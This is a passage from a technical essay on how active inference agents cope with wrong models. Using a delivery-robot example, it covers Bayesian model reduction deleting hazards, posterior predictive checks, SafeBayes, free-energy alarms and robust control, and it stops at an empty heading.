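They tested the agent on a game with three coloured balls. The agent can look at only one ball at a time. It can name a colour at any point, and it learns whether its answer was correct. The correct answer is the colour of the left ball if the centre ball is red, of the centre ball itself if it is green, and of the right ball if it is blue. The agent doesn't know this rule, but it has a list of 81 rules of the same general form, including the true one. It commits to a rule when the odds in its favour reach 16 nats, or about 8.9 million to 1.

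Seeking information clearly helped the agent find the rule. Over 64 simulated games, the full agent took about 19 rounds on average. When Friston and colleagues removed the information terms for both models and parameters, it took about 28. When they also removed the information term for hidden states, about half of the games ended after 64 rounds without an answer.

In one of the 64 games, the full agent committed to the wrong rule after only six rounds. Friston and colleagues treat this as an occasional case of jumping to conclusions. But if the true odds were 8.9 million to 1, even one mistake in 64 games would be very unlikely, so the agent must have overstated the odds, perhaps because it works from an approximate summary of its observations. If an agent overstates its odds, a high threshold gives less protection than its size suggests.

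The agent also explored without any preference between right and wrong answers, and gave as many as it could because both kinds were informative. Only once it knew the rule did it strongly prefer to avoid wrong answers. Its score tended to fall while it explored, since there are more wrong answers than right ones. This is harmless in a game about balls, but in most settings where caution matters, an agent most needs its preferences before it understands the situation.

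Suppose the robot gives equal weight to two models of the short corridor. In one, parcels never break there. In the other, they break at an unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Overall, the robot estimates a one in four chance that a parcel will break. A trip down the short corridor would provide about 0.22 nats of information about which model is right, so the new term lowers that corridor's score by 0.22. With the preferences from the earlier example, the risk is 1.18 nats, so the score is still 0.96 and the robot prefers the long corridor, which has a lower score of 0.31. With its preferences off, it would take the short corridor because that trip would provide more information. Seeking information is safe as long as the preferences stay on and one of the models already includes the possibility of damage.

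Friston and colleagues acknowledge that this last condition is a large one. They assume that the agent has already learned a model of the game and is missing only the rule for what counts as correct, and they call the choice of candidate models an outstanding issue. The researchers drew up the list of 81 rules themselves. If any combination of circumstances could be right or wrong, there would be 2 to the power of 432 possible rules, which they cut down by assuming certain symmetries between the balls and the answers. They mention that they could have included rules under which an answer counts only while the agent is looking at its starting point, but they left these out. If the game had worked that way, the agent would have gone on comparing 81 wrong rules. Comparison only identifies the best candidate, so a separate test is needed to find out whether any of the candidates is good.

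### Deleting a hazard before it strikes

Besides failing to add dangers, a self-revising model can remove one that it already includes. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot had remembered breakages and given the short corridor an unknown breakage rate, r, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The robot makes n trips and nothing breaks. Should it simplify its model by setting r to zero?

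If the rate is exactly zero, the probability of n safe trips is 1. If the rate is r, the probability is (1 − r)ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of r gives

∫₀¹ (1 − r)ⁿ dr = 1 / (n + 1)

The evidence therefore favours the hazard-free model by n + 1 to 1. The formula for Bayesian model reduction gives the same answer. It divides the robot's probability density for a rate of zero after n safe trips, which is n + 1, by the density before any trips, which is 1.

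This reasoning is sound, since a long run of safe trips is evidence that the corridor is safe, and often it will be. The problem is that the robot uses this evidence to delete the hazard. Suppose it does so once the odds reach 3 nats, or about 20 to 1, which takes 20 safe trips. If one parcel in a hundred breaks in that corridor, there is an 82% chance that the first 20 arrive intact, so the robot will probably delete a real hazard before encountering it.

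The outcome depends heavily on the threshold. AXIOM keeps any merge that does not lower its score, and a robot that applied the same standard to this deletion would drop the hazard after one safe trip, at odds of 2 to 1. With the 16-nat threshold used by Friston and colleagues, the robot would need about 8.9 million safe trips, or nearly five centuries at 50 trips a day. That robot would not delete the hazard too soon, but it would also never get the benefits of a simpler model.

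What happens after the deletion matters even more. Suppose the floor is sound for the first 20 trips and the robot deletes the hazard. Then a join in the floor works loose, and one parcel in five starts to break. The robot should switch to the long corridor when its estimate of the breakage rate passes about 8.5%. There are three ways this could go:

- If the robot had kept the unknown rate in its model, its estimate after 20 safe trips would be 1 in 22. One or two broken parcels would be enough to make it switch.
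- If it deleted the hazard but holds the new model loosely, with the weight of a single observation, it can also recover quickly. A breakage on the very next trip would raise its estimate to one in two.
- If it deleted the hazard and holds the new model firmly, recovery is slow. Friston and colleagues suggest multiplying the counts in a selected model by a large number, such as 512, to stop the agent from exploring further. With 512 imaginary safe trips behind it, the robot would need about 380 more trips, and about 76 broken parcels, before it switched.

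In the last case, the robot records every broken parcel and updates correctly each time, but it started with more confidence than 20 trips could justify.

The n + 1 result depends on the uniform prior, which treats a 90% breakage rate as no less likely than a 1% rate, so a few safe trips count heavily against a model with that prior. If the designer instead uses a prior concentrated on low rates, with an average of 1 in 100, the odds after n safe trips are only 1 + n/99 to 1, and the robot needs 1,890 safe trips to reach 3 nats. A hazard that strikes one trip in 100 would almost certainly occur before then, but one that strikes one trip in 10,000 would have an 83% chance of not occurring before the robot deleted it.

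Whether that is acceptable depends on the hazard. Losing one parcel in 10,000 matters little, but knocking over one patient in 10,000 trips might matter a great deal. The calculation gives the same odds for both, because evidence measures how well a model predicts the data, not how bad a wrong prediction would be.

Friston and colleagues' general theory includes a prior over models that depends on expected free energy. This prior favours models in which observations reveal a lot about hidden states, and also models in which the agent expects outcomes it prefers. Taken literally, the second part would make a model without breakages more probable because the agent doesn't want breakages. Their experiment doesn't do this because it starts with all 81 rules equally likely, but anyone using the full version for safety would need to remove or reverse this bias.

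### Protecting parts of the model from deletion

Defenders of self-revising models can reasonably reply that a designer can decide what the agent is allowed to revise. Bayesian model reduction tests only the simplifications on its list. If the designer leaves "parcels never break" off the list, the robot can't adopt it, however many safe trips it makes. The robot's preferences are not at risk either, because they are separate from the parameters that reduction works on.

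A preference against a hazard has no effect if the forecast rules the hazard out, so the designer also has to constrain the forecast, for example by never letting the estimated breakage rate fall below 1%. A 1% minimum raises the short corridor's score only from 0.018 to 0.031 nats, still far below the long corridor's 0.312, so the robot keeps using the short corridor while it is safe. A minimum of 10% would keep the robot out of the short corridor permanently, so the designer has to choose the minimum carefully.

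Another option is to delete nothing. In *Possible Principles*, Da Costa and colleagues point out that several structures may explain the same data equally well, and that an agent which settles on one is liable to overfit. They recommend keeping several and weighting them by probability. After 20 safe trips, a robot that did this would give the hazardous model a weight of 1 in 22 and estimate the chance of a breakage at about 0.2%. After one broken parcel, the estimate would jump to almost 9%. This seems clearly better than deleting the hazard, at least when there are only two models to keep. But the computation required grows quickly with the number of variables, because the number of possible structures grows faster than exponentially, which is why agents prune their models at all.

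These measures protect the model's knowledge of hazards that somebody has already put in it. The most promising way to cover the rest is what *Possible Principles* calls core knowledge, meaning general facts that would hold in any world the agent might encounter. Human infants seem to start with at least seven systems of such knowledge, including ones for objects, places and other agents. One example is that objects cannot affect each other at a distance, whereas agents can. For a delivery robot, it might be useful to know that fragile things break when jolted. With that built in and protected, nobody would need to list the bad join in the floor or the lift that stops too hard, because the robot would have a reason to be careful with a parcel the first time it felt a bump.

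AXIOM offers a small test of this idea. After changing the colours in its games, the researchers told the agent to identify objects by shape and ignore colour. This removed the drop in performance in Explode, where the objects have different shapes. It made no difference in Hunt and Fruits, because some of the objects to collect have the same shape as the objects to avoid. The researchers knew to build in this rule because they had changed the colours themselves.

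This leaves the question of where core knowledge should come from. *AXIOM* lists as a limitation that people engineered the agent's priors instead of the agent discovering them. *Possible Principles* notes that evolution supplied ours. But this took a very long time and happened largely through the deaths of animals with worse priors. A designer who wants to avoid that process for a robot has to supply the knowledge in advance, which again means anticipating what might go wrong, although in broader categories than before.

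Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a modeller generally doesn't know the process that generates the data, and so can't draw up a set of candidate models that is sure to contain it. They propose a very flexible family of models, built from standard parts that an agent can stack and combine, but they expect even this family to be too limited for many purposes. A robot using such a family could discover wet floors, loose joins and Friday cleaning without anyone having listed them. It would still need a sensor that can detect a broken parcel and a preference against broken parcels.

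## The view that a model must be tested against data, and not only against rivals

Many statisticians think that finding the best model on a list is not enough. The robot should also compare that model directly with the data, without using any rival, and be prepared to find that the model is bad.

### Why model evidence only ranks models

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each model M on a list as

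P(M | data) = P(M) P(data | M) / Σ P(M′) P(data | M′)

Bayes' rule divides by a sum over only the listed models, so their probabilities always add up to 1. If every model had assigned the data a probability a million times lower, that factor would cancel and the models' probabilities would stay the same.

Suppose the robot has two models of its trip times through the short corridor. Both have a standard deviation of 5 seconds, but one has an average of 100 seconds and the other 110. Over 50 trips, the robot averages 103 seconds. The evidence favours the first model by 40 nats, far more than the 16 nats at which Friston and colleagues' agent commits to a rule. But under that model, the average of 50 trips should nearly always fall within 1.5 seconds of 100, so the robot is almost certain of a model that is inconsistent with its data.

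Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, trace this to the fact that a Bayesian agent's beliefs can never leave the range of its prior. One remedy is to add "none of the above" to the list, but Bayes' rule then needs the probability of the data under that option, and they warn that the choice of that probability can change the results substantially. AXIOM's blank component is such an option. In the earlier example, widening the blank from a standard deviation of 50 seconds to 500 would raise the trip length that triggers a new component from about 115 seconds to about 119. It is hard to say which figure is right, because the blank stands for whatever the designer didn't think of.

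### Checking a model by simulating from it

The statistician George Box argued in 1980 that criticising a model is a different task from estimating its parameters. His check compares the data with what the whole model, prior included, would have predicted in advance. Gelman and Shalizi prefer to check the model after fitting it. The analyst draws parameter values from the fitted model, uses them to simulate many data sets the same size as the real one, and chooses some quantity T to compare:

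p = Pr( T(simulated data) ≥ T(real data) )

If p is close to 0 or 1, the fitted model would rarely produce data like the real data. Svensson, Zachariah and Schön (2017), in *How consistent is my model with the data?*, give a reason to prefer the later check to Box's. Box's check averages over every model in the class, but it is more useful to know whether the best ones fit.

Suppose the robot makes ten trips a day from Monday to Friday. Its trips average 100 seconds from Monday to Thursday and 115 on Fridays, when the cleaners wash the floor. Within each day the standard deviation is 5 seconds. The robot's model doesn't include the day of the week, so it fits a single bell curve with an average of 103 seconds and a standard deviation of 7.8. The table compares the real week with weeks simulated from that curve. An "error" is the difference between a trip's time and 103 seconds.

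| Quantity checked | Real week | Middle 95% of simulated weeks | Simulated weeks at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trip | 103 s | 101 to 105 s | about half |
| Longest trip | 123 s | 114 to 129 s | about a quarter |
| Friday average minus average of other days | 15 s | −5 to 5 s | fewer than 1 in a million |
| Correlation between each error and the next | 0.53 | −0.3 to 0.3 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

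The model passes the first two checks and clearly fails the others. The Friday check requires someone to suspect that Fridays are different. The last check looks only for runs of similar errors, so nobody has to suspect a particular day, and it would work equally well if the problem occurred on Tuesdays.

Gelman and Shalizi give the example of a study of whether redrawing electoral districts in American states favours one party. The usual model assumed that redrawing shifts partisan bias by a constant amount. Before they had a better model to compare it with, the researchers saw from a graph that this assumption was wrong, since bias before an election predicted bias after it much less well in states that had redrawn their districts. Once they allowed for this, they concluded that the main effect of redrawing was to reduce bias, whichever party it had favoured.

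### What updating does when every model is wrong

A Bayesian agent with only wrong models doesn't stay undecided. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under certain conditions, its belief settles on whichever models are closest to the truth in KL divergence. Gelman and Shalizi give an approximate formula for the probability of parameters θ after n observations:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) exp( −n (d(θ) − d\*) )

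Here d(θ) is the per-observation divergence of the true process from the model, and d\* is the smallest such divergence among the models on the list. Every model with a larger divergence loses probability exponentially fast.

The robot has already fitted the closest bell curve. Suppose a delivery is late if it takes more than 115 seconds, and the robot's preferences are 0.9 for on time and 0.1 for late. The fitted model predicts that 6% of trips will be late, which gives the short corridor a risk of about 0.01 nats. On Fridays, however, half the trips are late, so the true risk is 0.51 and the robot should take the long corridor, whose risk is 0.31. More weeks of similar data only make the robot surer of its 103-second estimate. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that more data usually reduce the influence of a bad prior but generally can't correct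 a wrong model. The agent's stated uncertainty about its parameters is also unreliable, because Bayesian intervals no longer match the real variation of estimates as they usually do.

An agent can become confident in one model even when its models are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes an agent that tosses a fair coin but believes that the probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, there is a 37% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten, in which case the agent gives odds of at least a million to one in favour of one of the two models.

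### Down-weighting the data

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment tested Bayesian updating in linear regression. The task was to predict a number from up to 50 others, of which only the first four mattered. The models ranged from one with no predictors to one with all 50, and every model assumed that the noise had the same variance at every point. In the data, the variance differed between points. A coin toss decided whether each point was "easy", with every value exactly zero and no noise, or ordinary, with twice the noise variance of a comparison experiment in which the models were correct.

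Over 30 runs, standard Bayesian updating favoured models with far too many predictors, even though the easy points lie exactly on the correct line and might be expected to help. It predicted badly and underestimated how large its errors would be. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data to do so with 100 available predictors than with 50. With correct models it did very well in both cases.

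This happened even though the closest model in KL divergence was good and had the right four predictors. An average over many overcomplicated models can make confident predictions at the easy points and vague ones elsewhere. No single model on the list can do that, so the average predicts the data better than the best model does, and the agent has little reason to abandon the bad models that make it up. Berk's result describes where belief ends up, and an agent may act on bad models for a long time before then.

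Their remedy raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, which is usually less than 1:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) P(data | θ)^η

At η = 1 the agent updates as usual, and at η = 0 it ignores the data. SafeBayes tries a range of values. For each one, it goes through the data in order, fits the models to the points so far, and measures how well individual models drawn from the result predict the next point. It then chooses the η with the lowest total loss. Because it scores the models individually, bad models raise the loss even when their average predicts well.

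SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard updating when the models were correct, but far better when they were wrong. It needed about twice as much data when the models were wrong, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian methods failed, and so did several standard ways of choosing the number of predictors, including forms of cross-validation. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that the data were "evilly chosen" and that they don't yet know how often real data behave this way.

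*Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) adapts SafeBayes to networks by choosing the weight η according to how well the model predicts blocks of unseen links. But according to *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026), if down-weighted and ordinary updating both converge, they converge on the same models. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) gives an example in which an analyst fits a straight line to a curve. Changing the weight changes the spread of belief, but the target remains the best straight line. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) shows that a single weight can correct the uncertainty of all the parameters together only in a special case.

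Down-weighting would therefore not teach the robot about Fridays. With η = 0.4, the 40 nats in favour of its 100-second model become 16, which is still overwhelming. Whether down-weighting makes the robot more careful depends on its prior. If it starts with every breakage rate equally likely and makes 20 safe trips, η = 0.4 makes those trips count as eight. Its estimated breakage rate is then 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 22, which is high enough to make it take the long corridor. But if its prior already favoured a low breakage rate, down-weighting would make it slower to learn from broken parcels.

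Jewson describes another family of remedies, which replace the likelihood with a measure less sensitive to outliers. These methods help when an outlier is a recording error, but a broken parcel may also look like an outlier. An agent that learns to ignore rare, extreme observations could ignore the only evidence of a hazard.

### Free energy as an alarm

An active inference agent already computes a possible test of its model, since persistently high variational free energy can be a sign that the model is wrong. Whether the value is too high depends on how much surprise the model predicts. A correct model of a fair coin assigns 0.69 nats of surprise to every toss. The range sensor model described earlier allows for one misreading in a thousand, when the true rate is one in twenty. If the robot can tell afterwards which readings were wrong, its average surprise is 0.35 nats, which is half that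 of the coin but far above the 0.008 nats its model predicts.

The agent therefore needs to compare its surprise with the level its model predicts. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) points out that this level is the entropy of observations. When the hidden state is known, it equals the ambiguity term, which the agent has already calculated. For the short corridor, where the predicted probabilities of on time, late and damaged are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, it is 0.22 nats per trip. One damaged parcel produces 4.6 nats, but the model predicts an average of one per 100 trips. Over 100 trips, the predicted total is about 22 nats, with a standard deviation of 8. If four parcels are late and two are damaged, the actual total is 27 nats, which is within one standard deviation of the prediction. If four are late and 20 are damaged, the total is 109 nats, far above the prediction.

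Too little surprise can also be a warning. Svensson and colleagues check whether simulated data are usually more surprising than the real data or usually less. Suppose the robot's clock sticks and records every trip as exactly 100 seconds. If the robot's model has an average of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 5, each trip produces 2.53 nats of surprise instead of the predicted 3.03 (for continuous quantities, the surprise depends on the unit of measurement). After 50 trips, the average surprise is five of its own standard deviations below the predicted value. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) developed a similar test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, because neural networks that model data sometimes give higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to their training data, and a test for high surprise alone would miss such cases.

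An agent can also compare how far its beliefs moved with how far it expected them to move. *Information gains from Monte Carlo Markov Chains* (2019) describes this statistic. In active inference, the expected movement of beliefs about the parameters is called novelty, and the agent already computes it. Take a robot that started with every breakage rate equally likely and has made 20 safe trips. It expects the next trip to shift its beliefs by 0.019 nats. A breakage shifts them by 0.40, about 20 times as far. The robot gave a breakage a 1 in 22 chance, so a single one is only a mild warning that its model is wrong, but several in a row would be a strong one.

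*Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2021) uses the prediction errors in free energy to trigger an alarm when a sensor fails. The alarm's threshold is set to keep the chance of a false alarm at each check below a limit the user chooses. In simulations of a two-jointed arm with a camera and position sensors, the alarm made the controller ignore a position sensor that had frozen. The affected joint ended up within 0.2 degrees of its target, compared with almost 10 degrees when the controller kept using the sensor.

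This alarm required a change to the controller. A standard active inference controller represents its goal as a prediction that the arm will move towards the target, so prediction errors jump whenever somebody changes the target, even though nothing is wrong. They also rise if the arm gets stuck after a collision, which a hospital would want to know about but which isn't a sensor fault. Baioumy and colleagues moved the goal into a separate part of the model so that it no longer biased the arm's estimate of its own position.

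*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) stresses that free energy is only an upper bound on surprise. It can therefore be high even when the agent's model is good, if its approximate inference is poor. A sensible precaution would be to simulate data from the model, run the agent's own inference on them, and use the resulting free energy as the baseline.

### What a check can miss

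A check detects only the kind of misfit it tests for. On the same data, the robot's model passed the check on its longest trip but failed the one on Fridays. Sometimes no check would detect the misfit. Svensson and colleagues generated a series of numbers that could not fall below −0.3 and tested a model that lacked this limit. They note that the misfit was impossible to detect for about 120 steps, during which the series hardly touched the limit. Similarly, if a robot has travelled only on dry floors, no check of its data can detect that its model is wrong about wet ones.

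Gelman and Shalizi reply that the aim is to look for errors that would spoil the conclusions that matter. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* suggests a similar standard for active inference, that the model must capture whatever affects the agent's ability to realise its preferences. By this standard, the robot should check its predictions of late and damaged parcels first. General-purpose checks can find some errors that nobody anticipated. In an example from Mukhopadhyay's *Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* (2022), a physicist's model is a smooth, declining curve, but a tenth of the 10,000 data points come from a hidden bump. A graph comparing the data with the model across the whole range shows that the model is wrong and where the bump is. However, such checks work only for quantities that the agent records.

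A flexible noise estimate can keep the alarm from detecting misfit. If the robot fixes its model at an average of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 5, the week with the wet Friday produces an average surprise of 3.93 nats per trip, nine standard deviations above the predicted 3.03. If the robot fits the average and the noise to the data, both figures become 3.47 and the alarm does not go off. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) proves a version of this for linear regression. With freely fitted noise and a standard uninformative prior, a check based on the log-likelihood returns the same p-value whatever the data are. Some statisticians had proposed using this check to choose η. Le found that in such models it typically picks the smallest η available, which makes prediction intervals 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as they should be.

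The same thing can happen in a robot. In *Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference* (2021), Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues let the arm learn how noisy each sensor was instead of using an alarm. When a sensor froze, the arm gradually stopped relying on it. This cut the mean squared error in its estimate of the affected joint's position by a factor of about 66, but the system gave no warning. Baioumy and colleagues suggest running a separate fault detector for users who need one. A designer could also fix the noise level from a calibration test, or check whether successive errors are correlated as well as how large they are. The robot's successive errors still have a correlation of 0.53 after it has fitted the noise.

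Strict Bayesians object to this practice. Gelman and Shalizi cite Mark Schervish, who argued in his 1995 textbook that anyone willing to consider another model should add it to the list and update as usual. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list every model that might be right. They compare this to physics around 1900, when it was clear that Newtonian theory had serious problems before anyone had a replacement.

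A related complaint is that these checks are too lenient because they use the same data to fit the model and to test it. The check on the robot's average trip could never have failed, because the robot had chosen the model's average to match the data. Statisticians still disagree about how much this weakens the checks and how to correct them. An agent that runs continuously can avoid the problem by predicting each trip before making it, then testing the prediction against the result before learning from it.

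With enough data, though, nearly any model will fail, because even trivial errors become statistically detectable. The alarm should therefore depend on the error's size and consequences as well as on the p-value. In the robot's case, a 15-second delay on Fridays is large enough to matter, but a tenth of a second isn't.

A justified alarm also does not change the agent's scores. A robot that has just found that its model of the short corridor is wrong will still use that model to rank the corridors. The designer has to decide separately what the alarm should do, such as stop the robot or make it plan as if the corridor were worse than the model predicts.

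## The view that an agent should plan for the worst model near its own

To plan as if a corridor were worse than its model predicts, the robot needs a rule for how much worse and in what way, and robust control supplies one. The designer keeps the nominal model, surrounds it with a set of similar models, and has the robot take the action that does best under the worst model in the set. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought the idea from engineering into economics, say they want a decision rule that works well for a whole set of models around the decision maker's original one. The robot does not need to know which model is right or wait for an alarm.

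### Why engineers stopped trusting optimal controllers

By the 1970s, control engineers could compute the controller that minimizes the average of squared errors plus squared control effort for a linear system with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. If such a controller can measure the whole state of the system, it tolerates large errors in the model. For example, Michael Safonov and Michael Athans had shown that the system stays stable even if a motor responds twice as strongly as the model predicts. But most controllers have to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and nobody knew how much error they were guaranteed to tolerate. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no tolerance is guaranteed in that case.

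Doyle's proof is an example with two state variables, one motor and one sensor. At moderate settings, a motor about 6% stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable. As the designer puts more weight on accuracy and assumes more noise, the tolerance for error shrinks towards zero, and at extreme settings an error of 0.01% makes the system unstable. Engineers had often assumed extra noise in the hope of making a design less sensitive to model errors, but here it made the design more sensitive. Allowing for noise does not allow for a wrong model, and for the same reason the ambiguity term in expected free energy can't protect against one.

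H-infinity control, which George Zames proposed in 1981, bounds the damage directly. The designer lists the errors that should stay small, such as the robot's distance from the centre of the corridor, and the points where disturbances can enter. The disturbances have no probabilities. If the energy of a signal is the sum of its squares over time, the controller must guarantee, for every disturbance of finite energy, that

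energy of errors ≤ γ² × energy of disturbance

and the designer looks for a controller that makes γ small. With γ = 2, a disturbance with an energy of 1 causes errors with an energy of at most 4, whatever its shape or timing.

The bound also covers some mistakes in the model. Suppose a loosely packed parcel sways when the robot drifts off centre, and the swaying pushes the robot further off. The designer left this out of the model but can treat the pushes as a disturbance. As long as the pushes have less than a quarter of the energy of the drift that causes them, the robot and parcel can't drive each other into ever larger swings.

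The same guarantee describes a game. An imagined opponent picks the disturbance and tries to raise

energy of errors − γ² × energy of disturbance

while the controller tries to lower it. The guarantee holds if the opponent can never get this above zero. The opponent may disturb the robot as much as it likes, but it pays γ² for every unit of energy.

### An opponent who pays to distort the model

An active inference agent has a probabilistic model, so its opponent has to distort probabilities. Write L(x) for the loss from outcome x and P for a possible forecast of what action a will bring. The agent then solves a min-max problem:

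min over a, max over P in the ambiguity set, of Σ P(x) L(x)

Hansen and Sargent often replace the fixed set with a price. The opponent may choose any P at all but pays θ for each nat of KL divergence from the nominal forecast P̂, so the action's score is

max over P of [ Σ P(x) L(x) − θ D(P ‖ P̂) ]

QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture in an online economics course, calls the imagined opponent that picks the worst model near the agent's own an "evil alter ego". If the agent has little trust in its model, the opponent's penalty for departing from that model is low.

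The opponent's best choice turns out to be simple. Define

P\*(x) = P̂(x) e^(L(x)/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ P̂(x) e^(L(x)/θ)

Substituting this into the bracket and rearranging gives θ ln Z − θ D(P ‖ P\*). The first part does not depend on P. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when P equals P\*. The opponent therefore chooses P\*, and the score is

θ ln Σ P̂(x) e^(L(x)/θ)

The agent doesn't have to search through the alternative models, because the formula uses only the nominal one. The step from P̂ to P\* multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that rises exponentially with its loss. Hansen and Sargent call this exponential tilting in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*.

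Suppose the robot's model gives a 0.1% chance of damage in the short corridor and none in the long one. The chances of arriving on time or late are otherwise unchanged. The losses are the negative logarithms of the earlier preferences (0.899, 0.1 and 0.001), or 0.11 for on time, 2.30 for late and 6.91 for damaged.

| Price θ | Score, short corridor | Damage in the opponent's model of it | Score, long corridor |
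|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 0.22 | 0.1% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2.7% | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 39% | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 99.4% | 1.85 |

The robot switches to the long corridor when the penalty on the opponent falls to about 0.8. The opponent's model changes very quickly near that value, which is a good reason to examine it. Hansen and Sargent recommend inspecting the worst-case probabilities, although nobody has to believe them. A designer who finds a 39% breakage rate absurd can raise the penalty. Hansen and Sargent also warn that attending only to bad outcomes leads to extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions.

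A designer can instead limit the opponent to a fixed number of nats, which is the radius of a KL ambiguity set. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, show how the penalty and limit versions correspond, with θ as the rate at which the worst case deteriorates as the limit grows. They value the equivalence because some versions are easier to solve and others easier to interpret. For the robot, the same penalty gives a different radius in each corridor. At a penalty of 1 per nat, the opponent uses about 2.3 nats on the short corridor and 0.4 on the long one, because a small chance of a very large loss makes more distortion worthwhile.

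### Distrust of a model and dislike of risk

Control engineers already knew the exponential score as the objective of risk-sensitive control, which David Jacobson studied in 1973 and Peter Whittle in 1981. Risk-sensitive controllers are designed as if their model were exactly right, but they penalize variable losses ("risk" here has the economists' meaning).

Suppose the robot's loss is its trip time, which the model describes as a bell curve with an average of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 5. At a price of 10, the formula reduces to the average plus the variance divided by 2θ:

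100 + 25 / 20 = 101.25

A risk-sensitive controller adds the extra 1.25 seconds as a penalty for variability. In the robust version, the opponent raises the average trip to 102.5 seconds. This distortion has a KL divergence of 0.125 nats, which carries a penalty of 1.25 seconds. Subtracting that penalty gives 101.25 seconds again.

The calculation also connects the method to H-infinity control. Shifting a bell curve by h standard deviations produces a divergence of h²/2 nats, so a penalty on each nat also penalizes the disturbance's energy. For linear systems with squared losses, the robust controller can still plan as if the future were known and then insert forecasts. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* explains that only the forecasts change, with the decision maker deliberately tilting them against itself.

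Because the formula is the same, we can't tell from an agent's choices whether it distrusts its model or dislikes variability. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment separates the two motives. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds the same colours in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, although someone with no reason to favour either colour should expect even odds from both. Distrust of a guessed probability, unlike dislike of variability, can explain this preference.

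The free-energy literature has its own version of the formula. In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016), Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues derived a planner with one parameter that adjusts it from full trust in a Bayesian model to pure worst-case planning.

### A belt around several models

The robot may have more than one plausible model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues distinguish "structured" models, which the decision maker has reasons to take seriously, from "unstructured" ones, which serve only to test how badly things could go if all the structured models were wrong. They call the unstructured models a protective belt. With a KL penalty, the agent applies the exponential formula to each structured model and uses the worst score.

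Suppose an agent has two structured models of the short corridor, one with 0.1% damage and the other with 1%. If it plans for the worse of the two without a belt, it expects a loss of 0.28. Adding the belt, at a penalty of 2, raises this to 0.76. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the agent without a belt "misspecification neutral" because it is cautious about which of its models is right but acts as if one of them must be.

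They derive the criterion from two kinds of preference. The first is a preference the decision maker could defend to others. It ranks one plan above another only when the plan does at least as well under every structured model, taking into account the belt around each, so it leaves many pairs of plans unranked. The second must rank every pair, because the decision maker eventually has to act. A principle of caution links the two preferences by having the decision maker choose a sure outcome over an uncertain plan unless the first preference ranks the plan at least as high.

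Another of their axioms requires the decision maker to be indifferent between two plans that have the same results with probability 1 under every structured model. Suppose that none of a robot's models allows for breakages. The robot must then be indifferent between carrying a parcel in a free foam-lined box and carrying it without one, because the plans differ only in an event to which every model gives zero probability. Planning for the worst nearby model therefore protects against a wrong probability, but it gives no weight to an event that every structured model rules out.

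### Worst cases over many steps

A delivery involves many actions, and each could have its own worst case. A Markov decision process is the standard model of such problems, with states, actions, rewards and a probability for each next state. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published robust versions in which a set of possible probabilities replaces the single estimate. Using notation close to that of Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the value of a state s is

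V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β × min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

where r is the immediate reward, β discounts later rewards, and 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible probabilities for the next state. The planner works backwards from the end of the task. At each step, it assumes the worst probabilities for what comes next and then picks the best action.

This procedure is efficient because the opponent chooses separately for every state and action, a condition known as rectangularity. But rectangularity can also make the planner far too pessimistic. Derman and colleagues compare such a planner to a chess player who prepares for the worst reply in every position, even though some of those replies could not occur in the same game. Suppose the robot's short corridor has ten stretches and normally takes 100 seconds, and on some days a cleaner's cart blocks one stretch and adds 30 seconds.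 The real worst case is 130 seconds, but the planner prepares for 400 because a rectangular opponent can put a cart in all ten stretches.

Derman and colleagues also blame sets that are too large. Their agent counts the transitions it has seen, centres each set on the resulting estimate, and recentres the sets as data arrive. In their experiments, this gave a better balance between caution and performance, and the agent adapted to changes in its surroundings significantly faster than robust methods with fixed sets. However, they kept the size of the sets constant because optimising it as the data changed would have been too hard computationally.

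### How far a KL radius reaches

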